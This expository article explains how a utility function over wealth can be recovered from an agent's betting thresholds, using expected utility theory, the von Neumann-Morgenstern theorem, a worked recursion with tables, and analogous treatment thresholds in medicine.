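# Recovering a utility function over wealth from betting thresholds

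## Expected utility, indifference and the decision threshold

Expected utility theory is the prevailing account of rational choice under uncertainty. It describes an agent, which may be a person, a firm or a computer program, by its probabilities, which represent how likely it takes each outcome to be, and its utilities, which represent how it ranks the outcomes and how far apart it places them. An agent that fits the theory chooses the option with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. People can usually state a probability when asked, but they cannot state a utility, so researchers have to infer an agent's utility function from its choices.

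One way to recover an agent's utility function is to observe which bets it accepts. Suppose an agent is offered the same small bet many times and is more confident of winning on some occasions than on others. It will accept only when its confidence is high enough. This threshold depends on how much utility the agent stands to gain and lose, so it carries information about the utility function. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, used thresholds at different levels of wealth to reconstruct utility functions for language models. The theory behind their calculation is much older and applies to agents of any kind.

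### Gambles and expected utility

A gamble, or lottery, is a list of possible outcomes and their probabilities. When the outcomes are sums of money, the gamble's expected value is the average of those sums, weighted by their probabilities. *Remarks on Utility in Repeated Bets* (Megiddo, 2023) starts with a choice between $400 in cash and a gamble that pays $1,000 with probability one half and nothing otherwise. The gamble has an expected value of $500, yet many people would take the cash. A person is risk averse if she prefers receiving a gamble's expected value for certain to taking the gamble, and risk neutral if she is indifferent between the two. Neither attitude is irrational. Bonanno's (2015) open-access game theory textbook treats attitudes to risk as matters of taste.

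Expected utility accommodates both attitudes by averaging a function of the money in place of the money. If u(x) is the utility of ending up with x dollars, the gamble has an expected utility of

½ · u(1000) + ½ · u(0)

and the agent compares this number with u(400). One function that Megiddo tries is the natural logarithm of 1 + x. It gives u(0) = 0, u(400) = 5.994 and u(1000) = 6.909, so the gamble scores about 3.45 and the agent takes the cash by a wide margin. An agent with u(x) = x takes the gamble, 500 against 400. Both follow the same rule and differ only in the function.

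### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

A figure like 5.994 does not obviously mean anything. Early in the twentieth century, the economist Vilfredo Pareto and other ordinalists held that choices are the only secure evidence about utility and that they reveal only an order. If someone takes tea over coffee and coffee over milk, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 fit her choices, but so do 100, 0 and −8, as the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates. Averages of such numbers would be useless for comparing gambles, since a different, equally legitimate numbering could reverse the result.

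Frank Ramsey saw in 1926 that choices between gambles reveal more than choices between sure things. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern rediscovered the idea and gave it a simpler form in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). They consider someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk, and ask her to choose between a cup of coffee and a glass that will contain tea or milk at even odds. If she chooses the coffee, it is reasonable to conclude that the step from milk up to coffee matters more to her than the step from coffee up to tea. Her choice compares two differences in utility, which a ranking of the three drinks cannot do.

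Their theorem starts from conditions on an agent's preferences between gambles. The modern version, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), has four. Completeness requires that for any two gambles, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that if the agent finds one gamble at least as good as a second, and the second at least as good as a third, it also finds the first at least as good as the third. Continuity requires that when one gamble ranks between a better and a worse one, some mixture of the better and the worse is as good as the middle one. Independence requires that mixing the same third gamble, in the same proportion, into each of two gambles leaves the agent's preference between them unchanged. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's own list has separate conditions on how an agent orders prospects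 and on how prospects combine, but it leads to the same result.

By the theorem, any agent that meets the four conditions has a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function u, which assigns a number to each outcome. The agent prefers one gamble to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility, and is indifferent exactly when the two expected utilities are equal. Conversely, any agent that maximises the expectation of some function satisfies all four conditions.

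The existence of u has testable consequences. Suppose an agent prefers a 25% chance of $400 to a 20% chance of $1,000, with nothing as the alternative in both cases. If we set u(0) = 0, this preference means that 0.25 · u(400) exceeds 0.20 · u(1000). Multiplying both sides by four shows that the agent must also prefer $400 for certain to an 80% chance of $1,000. Bonanno works through the same inference with unnamed outcomes. We can make this prediction without knowing the utilities, and an agent that chose otherwise would have no von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function.

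The theorem determines a utility function only up to a positive affine transformation. If u represents an agent's preferences, so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function does. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is a transformation of this kind, with a = 9/5 and b = 32. Temperatures of 10, 20 and 30 degrees Celsius are 50, 68 and 86 degrees Fahrenheit. The second temperature is twice the first only in Celsius, but the steps between successive temperatures are equal on both scales. Likewise, utility levels and their ratios depend on the scale, but the relative sizes of differences do not. We can therefore choose two utility values freely, as the Celsius scale sets the freezing and boiling points of water at 0 and 100.

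Utility therefore summarizes choices and does not measure pleasure. An agent with u(1000) = 2 · u(400) does not necessarily enjoy the larger sum twice as much, since adding a constant to every value would change the ratio without changing any decision. Von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote that they had practically defined utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate", and warned that their argument gives no basis for comparing the utilities of different people. Bonanno adds that asking a person for her utility function would make no sense, because the function is a tool that an observer uses to represent her ranking. Philosophers still dispute whether utility also corresponds to something in the agent, such as strength of desire, but measurement does not require settling this, because both camps accept preferences as evidence about the function.

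### Matching a sure outcome to a gamble

The continuity condition already contains a recipe for measuring u. Pick the best and the worst of the outcomes under study and give them utilities of 1 and 0. Then take any outcome in between and look for the gamble between best and worst that the agent finds exactly as good. In Megiddo's example the extremes are $1,000 and nothing, and the question is what chance of $1,000 would be exactly as good to the agent as $400 in hand. If the answer is 87%, then

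u(400) = 0.87 · 1 + 0.13 · 0 = 0.87.

An indifference point is a situation in which an agent ranks two options equally. Here, the probability at which the agent is indifferent is the utility, so one indifference point yields one value of the function. An agent with the logarithmic function above would be indifferent at a probability of 0.87, which is 5.994 divided by 6.909. According to Bonanno, an observer needs at most m − 1 questions to recover the utilities of m outcomes, and the first question asks the agent to rank the outcomes.

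Bonanno's proof of the theorem shows why these few answers determine the agent's preferences over every other gamble. Consider a gamble that gives $400 with probability 0.5, $1,000 with probability 0.3 and nothing with probability 0.2. The agent is indifferent between $400 and an 87% chance of $1,000, so by independence that chance can replace the $400 in the gamble. The result is a gamble between $1,000 and nothing, with a probability of winning of 0.5 · 0.87 + 0.3 = 0.735. Any gamble over the three sums reduces in the same way to a single chance of the best outcome, and that chance equals the gamble's expected utility. An agent that prefers a larger chance of the best outcome must therefore rank gambles by expected utility.

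An observer can fix the scale with two outcomes that are not the best and worst, and still find the utilities of outcomes outside their range. Suppose that outcome a has utility 0, outcome b has utility 1, and the agent prefers a third outcome c to both. The observer looks for a gamble between a and c that the agent finds exactly as good as getting b for certain. If c has probability x in that gamble, then x · u(c) = 1, so u(c) = 1/x. For example, if x = 1/2, then u(c) = 2. For an outcome worse than both a and b, the observer looks for a gamble between that outcome and b that the agent finds exactly as good as getting a for certain. If b has probability x in that gamble, the utility of the worse outcome is −x/(1 − x).

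Finding utilities from choices requires assuming the expected utility rule, which itself takes utilities as given. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* defends this apparent circularity on the grounds that all measurement of hidden quantities works this way. A mercury thermometer gives a temperature only if we assume that mercury expands regularly with heat, and choices give a utility only if we assume that the agent weighs outcomes by their probabilities. That assumption can fail. If an agent ranks c between a and b but prefers c to every gamble between them, however good the odds, the matching procedure finds no indifference point and assigns c no utility.

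### The unit bet and its threshold

Matching requires the agent and the observer to agree on the probabilities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern insisted on interpreting probability as long-run frequency, because they considered subjective estimates a poor foundation for a numerical measure of utility. But many real bets have no known frequencies. When a person bets that she can answer a quiz question, or a program accepts a penalty if its code fails, the only probability available is the bettor's own estimate. The statistician Leonard Savage showed in 1954 that an agent's choices can reveal both its probabilities and its utilities, provided its preferences meet a somewhat longer list of conditions. Barkan and colleagues take the simpler approach of asking the agent for the probability.

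An agent's wealth, w, is its net holdings when a bet is offered, measured in units of the stake, and it may be negative. A unit bet adds one unit to wealth if the agent wins and removes one if it loses, and the agent may decline it. The stated confidence is the probability of winning that the agent reports. It may differ from the operative confidence, the probability that guides the decision, but for now the two can be treated as equal. The decision threshold, p_T(w), is the stated confidence above which an agent with wealth w accepts the unit bet and below which it declines.

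An agent that maximises expected utility, prefers more wealth to less and judges each bet on its own has exactly one such threshold at each level of wealth. If it declines, it keeps w and has utility u(w). If it accepts with confidence p, its expected utility is

p · u(w+1) + (1 − p) · u(w−1).

As p goes from 0 to 1, this quantity climbs in a straight line from u(w−1) to u(w+1). Because u is increasing, u(w) lies strictly between those two ends, and a rising straight line passes through an intermediate height once. Below the crossing the agent does better to decline, and above it to accept. At the crossing it is indifferent, because the line has climbed from u(w−1) exactly as far as u(w):

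u(w−1) + p_T(w) · [u(w+1) − u(w−1)] = u(w),

and solving for the threshold gives

p_T(w) = (u(w) − u(w−1)) / (u(w+1) − u(w−1)).

Megiddo gives the same formula for any three sums of money that shift together with the agent's wealth. The theory does not determine what the agent does at the threshold.

The function u must be increasing. If u took its highest value at w, the agent would decline at every level of confidence, and if u fell as wealth rose, the agent would accept when it expected to lose and decline when it expected to win. When u is increasing, the threshold lies strictly between 0 and 1, and its exact value depends on the shape of u. If u(w) = w, the threshold is one half at every level of wealth. If u is the square root of wealth, the threshold is about 71% for an agent that owns one unit, 53% for one that owns four and 51% for one that owns nine. It approaches one half as the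 unit at stake becomes a smaller part of the agent's wealth.

A threshold is a matching probability, like the 87% above. The sure outcome is the agent's present wealth, and the best and worst outcomes are its wealth after a win and after a loss. If the threshold is 71% at a wealth of one unit, the utility of one unit is 71% of the way from the utility of nothing to the utility of two units, although one unit is only halfway in money. In the standard procedure, someone adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent, whereas with unit bets the agent's confidence varies without anyone adjusting it, because some questions are harder than others. The observer then looks for the confidence level at which the agent starts accepting bets.

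The outcomes are levels of total wealth. An agent that starts with three units and wins ends up with four, and so does an agent that starts with five and loses. The thresholds at wealth levels of three, four and five therefore all depend on u(4), which is the utility of declining when wealth is four. Anyone who knows u can compute the threshold at every level of wealth. Conversely, if u is unknown, each measured threshold gives an equation relating three neighbouring values of u, and thresholds at successive levels of wealth share some of these values. If the agent maximises expected utility, its thresholds should therefore reveal its utility function.

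## The recursion from thresholds to utilities

At its decision threshold an agent is indifferent, so the utility of declining the unit bet equals the expected utility of accepting it:

u(w) = (1 − p_T(w)) · u(w−1) + p_T(w) · u(w+1).

If two of the three utilities are known, the equation gives the third. Barkan and colleagues apply it repeatedly, moving along the utility function one unit of wealth at a time.

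The calculation is easier to follow in terms of the differences between utilities. The utility step, d(w) = u(w) − u(w−1), is the gain in utility from the last unit of wealth. An agent with wealth w loses d(w) if the bet goes badly and gains d(w+1) if it goes well. To bring these steps into the equation, split the u(w) on the left into p_T(w) · u(w) and (1 − p_T(w)) · u(w), then collect the terms that share a probability:

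p_T(w) · [u(w+1) − u(w)] = (1 − p_T(w)) · [u(w) − u(w−1)].

On the left is the chance of winning times the utility at stake in a win, and on the right is the chance of losing times the utility at stake in a loss. The two balance at the threshold. Dividing both sides by p_T(w) gives

d(w+1) = [(1 − p_T(w)) / p_T(w)] · d(w).

So one threshold gives the ratio of two neighbouring utility steps. The factor in square brackets is the odds against winning at the threshold. If the threshold is 75%, the factor is 0.25/0.75, or one third, so the next unit of wealth adds a third as much utility as the last one did. The agent needs odds of three to one in its favour because a loss takes away three times as much utility as a win adds. At a threshold of 50% the two steps are equal, and below 50% the next unit adds more utility than the last.

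### Working along the chain

The ratios say nothing about the size of the first step, so the calculation needs a starting point. Setting u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, which only fixes the scale, makes d(1) equal to 1. From there the chain runs in both directions. Going up, each new step is the previous step times the factor, which gives the forward rule:

u(w+1) = u(w) + [(1 − p_T(w)) / p_T(w)] · [u(w) − u(w−1)].

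Going down, the same relation runs in reverse, with the factor turned upside down. This is the backward rule:

u(w−1) = u(w) − [p_T(w) / (1 − p_T(w))] · [u(w+1) − u(w)].

Suppose an agent has thresholds of 0.75, 0.70, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.55 at wealth levels of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The threshold at a wealth of 1 is 0.60, so the factor is 0.40/0.60 = 0.667. The step from 1 to 2 is 0.667 times the step from 0 to 1, so u(2) = 1.667. At a wealth of 2 the factor is 0.45/0.55 = 0.818, so the next step is 0.818 · 0.667 = 0.545 and u(3) = 2.212.

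Below zero, the threshold at a wealth of 0 gives a step of (0.60/0.40) · 1 = 1.5, so u(−1) = −1.5. The threshold at −1 gives a step of (0.70/0.30) · 1.5 = 3.5, so u(−2) = −5. The threshold at −2 gives a step of (0.75/0.25) · 3.5 = 10.5, so u(−3) = −15.5.

| Wealth w | Threshold p_T(w) | Factor (1 − p_T)/p_T | Step d(w) | Utility u(w) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | none | none | unknown | −15.5 |
| −2 | 0.75 | 0.333 | 10.5 | −5 |
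| −1 | 0.70 | 0.429 | 3.5 | −1.5 |
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.667 | 1.5 | 0 (fixed) |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.667 | 1 | 1 (fixed) |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.818 | 0.667 | 1.667 |
| 3 | none | none | 0.545 | 2.212 |

The chain reaches one unit past the observed thresholds at each end. An observer can learn u(3) without offering the agent a bet at a wealth of 3, because a bet at a wealth of 2 already involves the possibility of having 3. The chain gives utilities only at whole units, so an observer who wanted u(1.5) would have to offer bets with a smaller stake.

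It is also possible to write each utility directly in terms of the thresholds. Let r(w) stand for the factor (1 − p_T(w))/p_T(w). Each step above d(1) is a product of factors, and each utility is a sum of steps, so for any wealth w of 2 or more

u(w) = 1 + r(1) + r(1)·r(2) + … + r(1)·r(2)·…·r(w−1).

For the agent in the table, u(3) = 1 + 0.667 + 0.667 · 0.818 = 2.212. For a debt of m units the factors go into the denominators:

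u(−m) = −[1/r(0) + 1/(r(0)·r(−1)) + … + 1/(r(0)·r(−1)·…·r(−m+1))].

With m = 3, the terms are 1.5, 3.5 and 10.5, and again add up to 15.5. The factor r(1) appears in every term of the upper sum after the first, so the threshold at a wealth of 1 affects every utility above u(1). The threshold at a wealth of 2 affects only u(3) and the utilities after it.

When the threshold is the same at every level, the sum is a geometric series. An agent that always requires 60% has

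u(w) = 3 · [1 − (2/3)^w],

which gives 1.667 at a wealth of 2 and −1.5 at a wealth of −1, as in the table. Its utility never reaches 3, however rich it becomes, while its losses in utility grow by half with each further unit of debt.

The recursion needs exactly two fixed utilities to start. The first threshold relates three utilities, and each threshold at the next wealth level adds one equation and one new utility. So n consecutive thresholds link n + 2 utilities, two of which stay free. In the table, five thresholds link the seven utilities from u(−3) to u(3). In Barkan and colleagues' experiment, an agent's wealth could be any whole number from −8 to 8, so thresholds at all seventeen levels would link nineteen utilities, from u(−9) to u(9).

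### Why the recovered function always rises

Barkan and colleagues correctly report that all the utility functions they recovered from language models increase with wealth, "as required for a rational decision maker", but the method produces an increasing function from any thresholds strictly between 0 and 1.

If every threshold lies strictly between 0 and 1, then p_T(w), 1 − p_T(w) and their ratio r(w) are all positive. The starting step d(1) equals 1. Each step above it is a positive number times the step before, and each step below it is one positive number divided by another. Every step is therefore positive, so u rises with every unit of wealth.

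The thresholds do not need to follow any pattern. Suppose that someone picks 0.90, 0.20, 0.50, 0.05 and 0.80 at random for wealth levels of −2 to 2. The chain then gives utilities of −3.5, −1.25, −1, 0, 1, 20 and 24.75 for wealth levels of −3 to 3. An agent with this function would value its second unit of wealth nineteen times as much as its first, and its third only a quarter as much as its second. These preferences are strange, but the utility function is increasing and the agent could follow it perfectly.

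Conversely, any increasing function has thresholds strictly between 0 and 1, so each list of such thresholds corresponds to exactly one increasing function with u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1. With one unit-bet threshold per level of wealth, there are always two more unknowns than equations, so no list of such thresholds can contradict expected utility theory.

The paper's test of rationality has two parts. A rational agent should keep to one threshold at each level of wealth, and its decisions should maximise the expected value of some increasing utility function. An agent that meets the first condition with thresholds between 0 and 1 automatically meets the second, so all of the evidence must come from the first. An agent fails the first condition if, at the same wealth, it accepts some bets at 60% confidence and declines others at 80%. Even then, an observer can still find the threshold that best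 fits the agent's decisions, and the recursion will turn it into a smooth-looking part of an increasing curve.

### Extreme and missing thresholds

The proof needs thresholds strictly between 0 and 1, and the chain breaks at either limit. A threshold of 1 at a wealth of 2 would make the factor zero, so d(3) = 0 and u(3) = u(2). The agent would not value a third unit, so with two units it would never have a reason to bet. The chain cannot continue past this point because every later step is a multiple of zero. If the agent did have three units, it would have nothing to lose from a bet and, according to the chain, nothing to gain, so it would be indifferent at every level of confidence and have no threshold.

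A threshold of 0 at a wealth of 2 makes the forward rule divide by zero. The indifference equation then requires d(2) = 0, but the threshold at a wealth of 1 has already given d(2) = 0.667, so the two measurements conflict. Below the starting point, the roles of 0 and 1 are reversed, so a threshold of 0 makes the function flat and a threshold of 1 makes the backward rule divide by zero.

In practice, an apparent threshold of 0 or 1 usually means that the data do not locate the threshold. Suppose the agent in the table declines every bet at a wealth of 2, and its highest stated confidence on those bets was 90%. Its threshold is then at least 90%, so the factor is at most one ninth and u(3) lies between 1.667 and 1.741, which is a fairly narrow range. Acceptances are less informative. If the agent instead accepts every bet at that wealth and its lowest stated confidence was 40%, its threshold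 is at most 40%. The factor is then at least 1.5, so u(3) is at least 2.667, with no upper limit. For utilities below the starting point the reverse holds, and refusals leave the value without a lower limit.

A missing level does more damage in the middle of the chain than at its ends. Without the threshold at a wealth of 2, the agent in the table loses only u(3). But if the threshold at a wealth of 1 is missing, nothing connects d(2) to d(1). Call the unknown step s. The remaining threshold still gives d(3) = 0.818 · s, so

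u(2) = 1 + s and u(3) = 1 + 1.818 · s,

and s can be any positive number. Four thresholds now link seven utilities, which leaves three values free where convention can settle only two. The observer knows the shape of the function on each side of the gap, but not how large the upper part is compared with the lower part.

### Unequal stakes

Many bets offer a gain that differs from the possible loss. If the agent wins G units or loses L units, the indifference equation becomes

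p · u(w+G) + (1 − p) · u(w−L) = u(w),

and the same rearrangement gives the odds at the threshold:

p / (1 − p) = [u(w) − u(w−L)] / [u(w+G) − u(w)].

In *Probabilistic Risk Sensitivity and Loss Aversion in Cumulative Prospect Theory*, Vaidanis and Kountouris (2026) derive this formula for any increasing utility function. They measure an agent's sensitivity to risk by the ratio on the right, which is the utility lost in a loss divided by the utility gained in a win. Cumulative prospect theory is an alternative to expected utility theory in which people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point and distort probabilities.

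One half is the natural benchmark only when the stakes are equal. If utility is proportional to money, the odds at the threshold are L/G, so an agent that can win two units or lose one should accept at any confidence above one third. With the same bet, the agent in the table, at a wealth of 0, would lose 1.5 in utility or gain 1.667, so its threshold is 1.5/3.167, or about 47%. This is below the 60% it requires for a unit bet, because the prize is larger, but well above one third.

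Larger stakes can also repair a broken chain. Consider a bet of two units either way, offered to the same agent at a wealth of 0. If the threshold is 75%, then

0.75 · u(2) + 0.25 · (−5) = 0,

which gives u(2) = 1.667 without any threshold at a wealth of 1. When the threshold at a wealth of 1 is available as well, the two-unit bet becomes a prediction that can fail. The chain built from unit bets implies a threshold of exactly 75% for the two-unit bet, and an agent that required 90% would not be maximising the expected value of the function in the table.

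Different stakes can even show that no increasing function fits. Suppose that the agent, now with a wealth of 1, requires 60% for a unit bet and 65% for a bet that wins two units or loses one. The unit bet gives u(2) = 1.667 as before. The other bet gives

u(3) = 1 + (0.35/0.65) · 1 = 1.538,

which is less than u(2). The agent has asked for more confidence to take a better bet, and the recovered function falls as a result. A rising function is therefore informative when the observer has combined several kinds of bet, whereas unit bets alone guarantee it.

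Replacing all the unit bets with unequal ones leaves too few equations to determine the utilities, though. Suppose that every bet wins two units or loses one. Each equation now contains u(w−1), u(w) and u(w+2), so n consecutive thresholds (n ≥ 2) link n + 3 utilities. After the observer has fixed two, the n equations still leave one undetermined. Unit bets are the simplest design because each threshold relates only two adjacent steps in utility.

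### A single threshold in medicine

Doctors often have to decide whether to treat a patient before they are sure of the diagnosis. *Therapeutic Decision Making*, a 1975 paper by Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer in the New England Journal of Medicine, works out how likely the disease must be for treatment to be worthwhile. Its model considers one illness and one effective treatment. According to *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*, by Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi, the model assumes that a sick patient loses a finite benefit if untreated and that a healthy patient bears a finite cost if treated.

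Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the derivation with four utilities. Let U1 be the utility of treating a patient who has the disease, U2 of treating one who does not, U3 of leaving a sick patient untreated and U4 of leaving a healthy patient untreated. If the probability of disease is p, treatment has an expected utility of p·U1 + (1 − p)·U2, and no treatment has p·U3 + (1 − p)·U4. The benefit of treating the sick is B = U1 − U3, and the harm of treating the healthy is H = U4 − U2. The two options are equally good when p·B = (1 − p)·H, so the threshold is

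p = H / (B + H) = 1 / (1 + B/H).

The unit bet is a special case. An agent that declines a bet keeps its wealth whether or not it would have won, so U3 and U4 are both u(w), B is d(w+1) and H is d(w). Withholding treatment is itself a gamble on the patient's health, but the same formula applies because it depends only on the differences B and H. *Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds*, a teaching note by Kohn (2009), replaces the four utilities with the losses from the two possible mistakes. The odds at the threshold are the loss from treating a healthy person divided by the loss from failing to treat a sick one.

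Pauker and Kassirer calculated a threshold from known benefits and harms, but one can also start from the threshold and work out the ratio of benefit to harm. In *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008) consider a man who would have a biopsy for prostate cancer only if his risk were at least 20%. The odds at his threshold are one to four, so he regards a missed cancer as four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. A threshold of 50% would mean he regarded the two as equally harmful, which Vickers and colleagues consider unlikely for most men. They give a plausible range of 10% to 40%, which corresponds to ratios from nine down to one and a half. They then use the ratio to score diagnostic tests. At a threshold of 20%, a test gains one point for each cancer it finds and loses a quarter of a point for each unnecessary biopsy.

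The ratio can be useful even when nobody can put a number on the harms. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, argue that few clinicians use the 1975 method because it requires them to quantify every harm in advance. They propose calculating (1 − p)/p, the same expression as the factor in the chain, from the patient's own probability of disease. In one of their cases, a healthy woman with bacteria in her urine but no symptoms has about a 6% chance of developing a symptomatic infection. Treating her now makes sense only if undertreatment is at least 16 times as harmful as overtreatment. Nixon and colleagues judge that it is not, and recommend waiting.

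A ratio of two utility differences is the same on every utility scale, so interpreting a single threshold requires no normalisation. But one ratio does not determine the whole utility function. The recursion can link the ratios because each utility step is a prize at one level of wealth and a possible loss at the next. For example, d(3) is the utility that an agent with two units could gain and an agent with three could lose. Medical decisions seldom share outcomes in this way, so knowing how someone compares a missed cancer with a biopsy does not help determine how they compare a stroke with a bleed.

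Adding an option can also add a threshold. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer added the option of ordering a test first and found two thresholds. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, test between the two, and treat without testing above the upper one. An agent that could pay to check its answer before betting would also have two indifference points, and the unit-bet equation would describe neither.

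Djulbegovic and colleagues identify a more basic condition, that the utilities must not depend on the probability. This condition fails when doctors define a disease by the event that treatment is meant to prevent, as with recurrent blood clots. If the probability of disease is the chance of a clot and the utilities also include that chance, the calculation counts it twice. Djulbegovic and colleagues instead treat the patient's predisposition as certain and ask how high the risk of a clot must be to justify treatment. If treatment removes a fraction E of the risk and does harm H, measured as a share of the harm of a clot, the threshold is H/E, so it doubles for a patient who minds the harms of treatment twice as much.

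Such thresholds can differ widely depending on how researchers measure them. Mittman, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What constitutes high risk for venous thromboembolism?*, studied injections that prevent blood clots in hospital patients. Guidelines recommend the injections for patients at high risk but do not specify a probability. When asked what they would consider high risk, 214 doctors gave a median answer of 5%. In the records of 47,889 patients at the same group of hospitals, half of the patients received the injections once their predicted risk reached 1.25%. A published decision model gave a threshold of 0.3% without costs and 1% with them.

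The injections prevent about 46% of clots, so the formula H/E turns each threshold into a ratio of harms. A threshold of 5% implies that a clot is about 43 times as bad as the harm from the injections, one of 1.25% implies about 174 times, and one of 0.3% implies about 725 times. The ratio implied by the prescribing records is thus four times the one implied by the doctors' answers. Neither threshold is an exact measure of a doctor's preferences. The survey's scale ran from 0% to 10%, and the median answer fell exactly in the middle, so the scale may have influenced the answers. The 1.25% figure pools many doctors' decisions and uses risks from a statistical model instead of the doctors' own estimates, so it may not be any individual doctor's threshold.

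## Fixing two values and losing nothing

The chain starts from u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1. Barkan and colleagues choose these values "without loss of generality", because adding a constant to a utility function, or multiplying it by a positive constant, leaves the agent's preferences unchanged. If an observer knows how an agent ranks every possible gamble, the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem guarantees that the utility function is fixed except for these two changes. A short list of unit-bet thresholds gives the observer much less information, but if the list has no gaps, it also fixes the utility function up to the same two changes.

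### Rescaling keeps every equation true

Suppose that u satisfies the indifference equation at every level of wealth where the observer has a threshold. Pick any two numbers a and b, and let v(w) = a·u(w) + b. To check whether v satisfies the same equation, put it into the side that describes accepting the bet, writing p for p_T(w):

(1 − p) · [a·u(w−1) + b] + p · [a·u(w+1) + b]
= a · [(1 − p)·u(w−1) + p·u(w+1)] + b · [(1 − p) + p].

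The first square bracket on the last line equals u(w), because u satisfies the equation. The second equals 1, because the two probabilities cover every case. The expression is therefore a·u(w) + b, which is v(w), the utility of declining. The multiplier a factors out of the average because it scales every utility equally, and the constant b is unchanged by averaging because the agent receives it whether it wins or loses.

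The utilities of the agent in the worked example run from −15.5 at a wealth of −3 to 2.212 at a wealth of 3. Multiplying them by a = 4 and adding b = 10 gives −52, −10, 4, 10, 14, 16.667 and 18.848. At a wealth of 0, the agent still needs 60% confidence to bet 1, because 0.4 · 4 + 0.6 · 14 = 10, the new utility of a wealth of 0.

### No other function fits

The converse is that any two functions that satisfy the equations for the same thresholds differ only in scale. Let u be the function from the chain, with u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, and let v be any other solution. Choose

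a = v(1) − v(0) and b = v(0).

The function a·u + b then agrees with v at wealth 0 and 1, and it satisfies all the indifference equations by the first half of the proof. The equations determine every other value from those two. The forward rule calculates the value at 2 from the values at 0 and 1, then the value at 3 from those at 1 and 2, and so on, while the backward rule does the same below zero. Two solutions that agree at 0 and 1 must therefore agree everywhere, so v = a·u + b.

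The argument works because the recursion is second-order, so each new value depends on the two before it. In the Fibonacci sequence, for example, each number is the sum of the previous two, and a different starting pair gives a different sequence. A second-order rule has two free constants, one for each starting value. A change of scale also has two, a and b, which account for all the freedom the rule allows.

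The proof needs an unbroken chain of thresholds strictly between 0 and 1. If the chain has a gap, two functions can satisfy all the remaining equations and agree at 0 and 1 but differ at 2. No values of a and b turn one into the other, and they predict different choices.

Bonanno proves the corresponding result for an agent's whole ranking of gambles in a different way. He rescales two candidate functions so that the worst outcome has utility 0 and the best has utility 1, and supposes that they still disagree about some outcome in between, for example that one gives it 0.7 and the other 0.6. A gamble with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst is then exactly as good as that outcome according to the first function, but better than it according to the second, so the two functions cannot describe the same agent. Bonanno's proof can use any gamble, whereas the recursion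 reaches the same conclusion from unit bets alone. Five thresholds therefore determine how an agent that maximises expected utility ranks every gamble over the seven levels of wealth from −3 to 3.

### Why u(1) must exceed u(0)

Neither half of the proof required a to be positive. Multiplying the example's utilities by −1 gives 15.5, 5, 1.5, 0, −1, −1.667 and −2.212, which also satisfy all five equations. At a wealth of 0, for instance, 0.4 · 1.5 + 0.6 · (−1) = 0. An agent with this function would prefer debt to wealth. A constant function, with a = 0, also satisfies every equation, but it describes an agent that does not care how much wealth it has.

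The equations cannot rule these functions out, because they record only where the agent is indifferent, and an indifference point does not show on which side of it the agent bets. That information comes from the difference between accepting and declining at a given confidence p:

p·u(w+1) + (1 − p)·u(w−1) − u(w) = (p − p_T(w)) · [u(w+1) − u(w−1)].

If u rises with wealth, the bracket on the right is positive and accepting is better whenever p exceeds the threshold. If u falls, the bracket is negative and accepting is better whenever p is below the threshold. An agent with the reversed function and a threshold of 60% would accept a bet with a 40% chance of winning and refuse one with an 80% chance. A decision threshold is defined as a confidence above which the agent accepts, so a must be positive.

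The observer needs to fix the direction of the curve at only one level of wealth. Each utility step is a positive multiple of its neighbour, so all the steps have the same sign as d(1), and requiring u(1) > u(0) is enough to make utility increase with wealth. An observer who set u(0) = 1 and u(1) = 0 would get the whole curve upside down.

Barkan and colleagues write that preferences are invariant under affine transformations, omitting the word "positive", but they have already assumed that utility increases with wealth. Their method for locating thresholds also relies on this assumption. They look for the confidence level that best separates accepted bets from declined ones, counting a decision as a match only if the agent accepted above that level or declined below it. An agent that sought losses would fit this rule badly.

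### What a change of scale preserves

The table compares some quantities for the same agent on the original scale and on the scale with a = 4 and b = 10.

| Quantity | u(0) = 0, u(1) = 1 | u(0) = 10, u(1) = 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of owing one unit, u(−1) | −1.5 | 4 |
| Utility of three units, u(3) | 2.212 | 18.848 |
| Ratio of two levels, u(3)/u(2) | 1.327 | 1.131 |
| Utility step d(3) | 0.545 | 2.182 |
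| Ratio of two steps, d(3)/d(2) | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| Threshold at a wealth of 2 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Replacing u with au + b, where a > 0, can change utility levels, their ratios and their signs. A negative utility therefore does not mean that the agent is badly off, since a different choice of b could make it positive. Differences in utility do not depend on b, but they do depend on a, so the size of a single difference has no meaning either. A ratio of two differences depends on neither, and thresholds are such ratios, so they stay the same. The agent's absolute risk aversion, the measure of curvature −u''/u', also stays the same, because differentiating removes b and dividing removes a.

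According to Arbital's online encyclopedia article *Utility function*, the total utility an agent has gained over its life also has no fixed value, because doubling every utility would double the total without changing anything the agent does.

A ratio between distant steps can also be stated in terms of choices. In the worked example, the step from −3 to −2 is 10.5 times as large as the step from 0 to 1. The agent would therefore be indifferent between shifting one percentage point of probability from a wealth of −3 to a wealth of −2 and shifting 10.5 percentage points from a wealth of 0 to a wealth of 1. An observer could test this prediction without mentioning utility.

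The strength of a single preference has no such meaning. With zero wealth and 90% confidence, accepting a unit bet raises the agent's expected utility by 0.3 · 2.5 = 0.75 on the first scale and by 3 on the second. The agent prefers to accept on both scales, and the ratio of this margin to the margin on another bet is the same, but neither scale can establish that the agent wants the bet "a lot".

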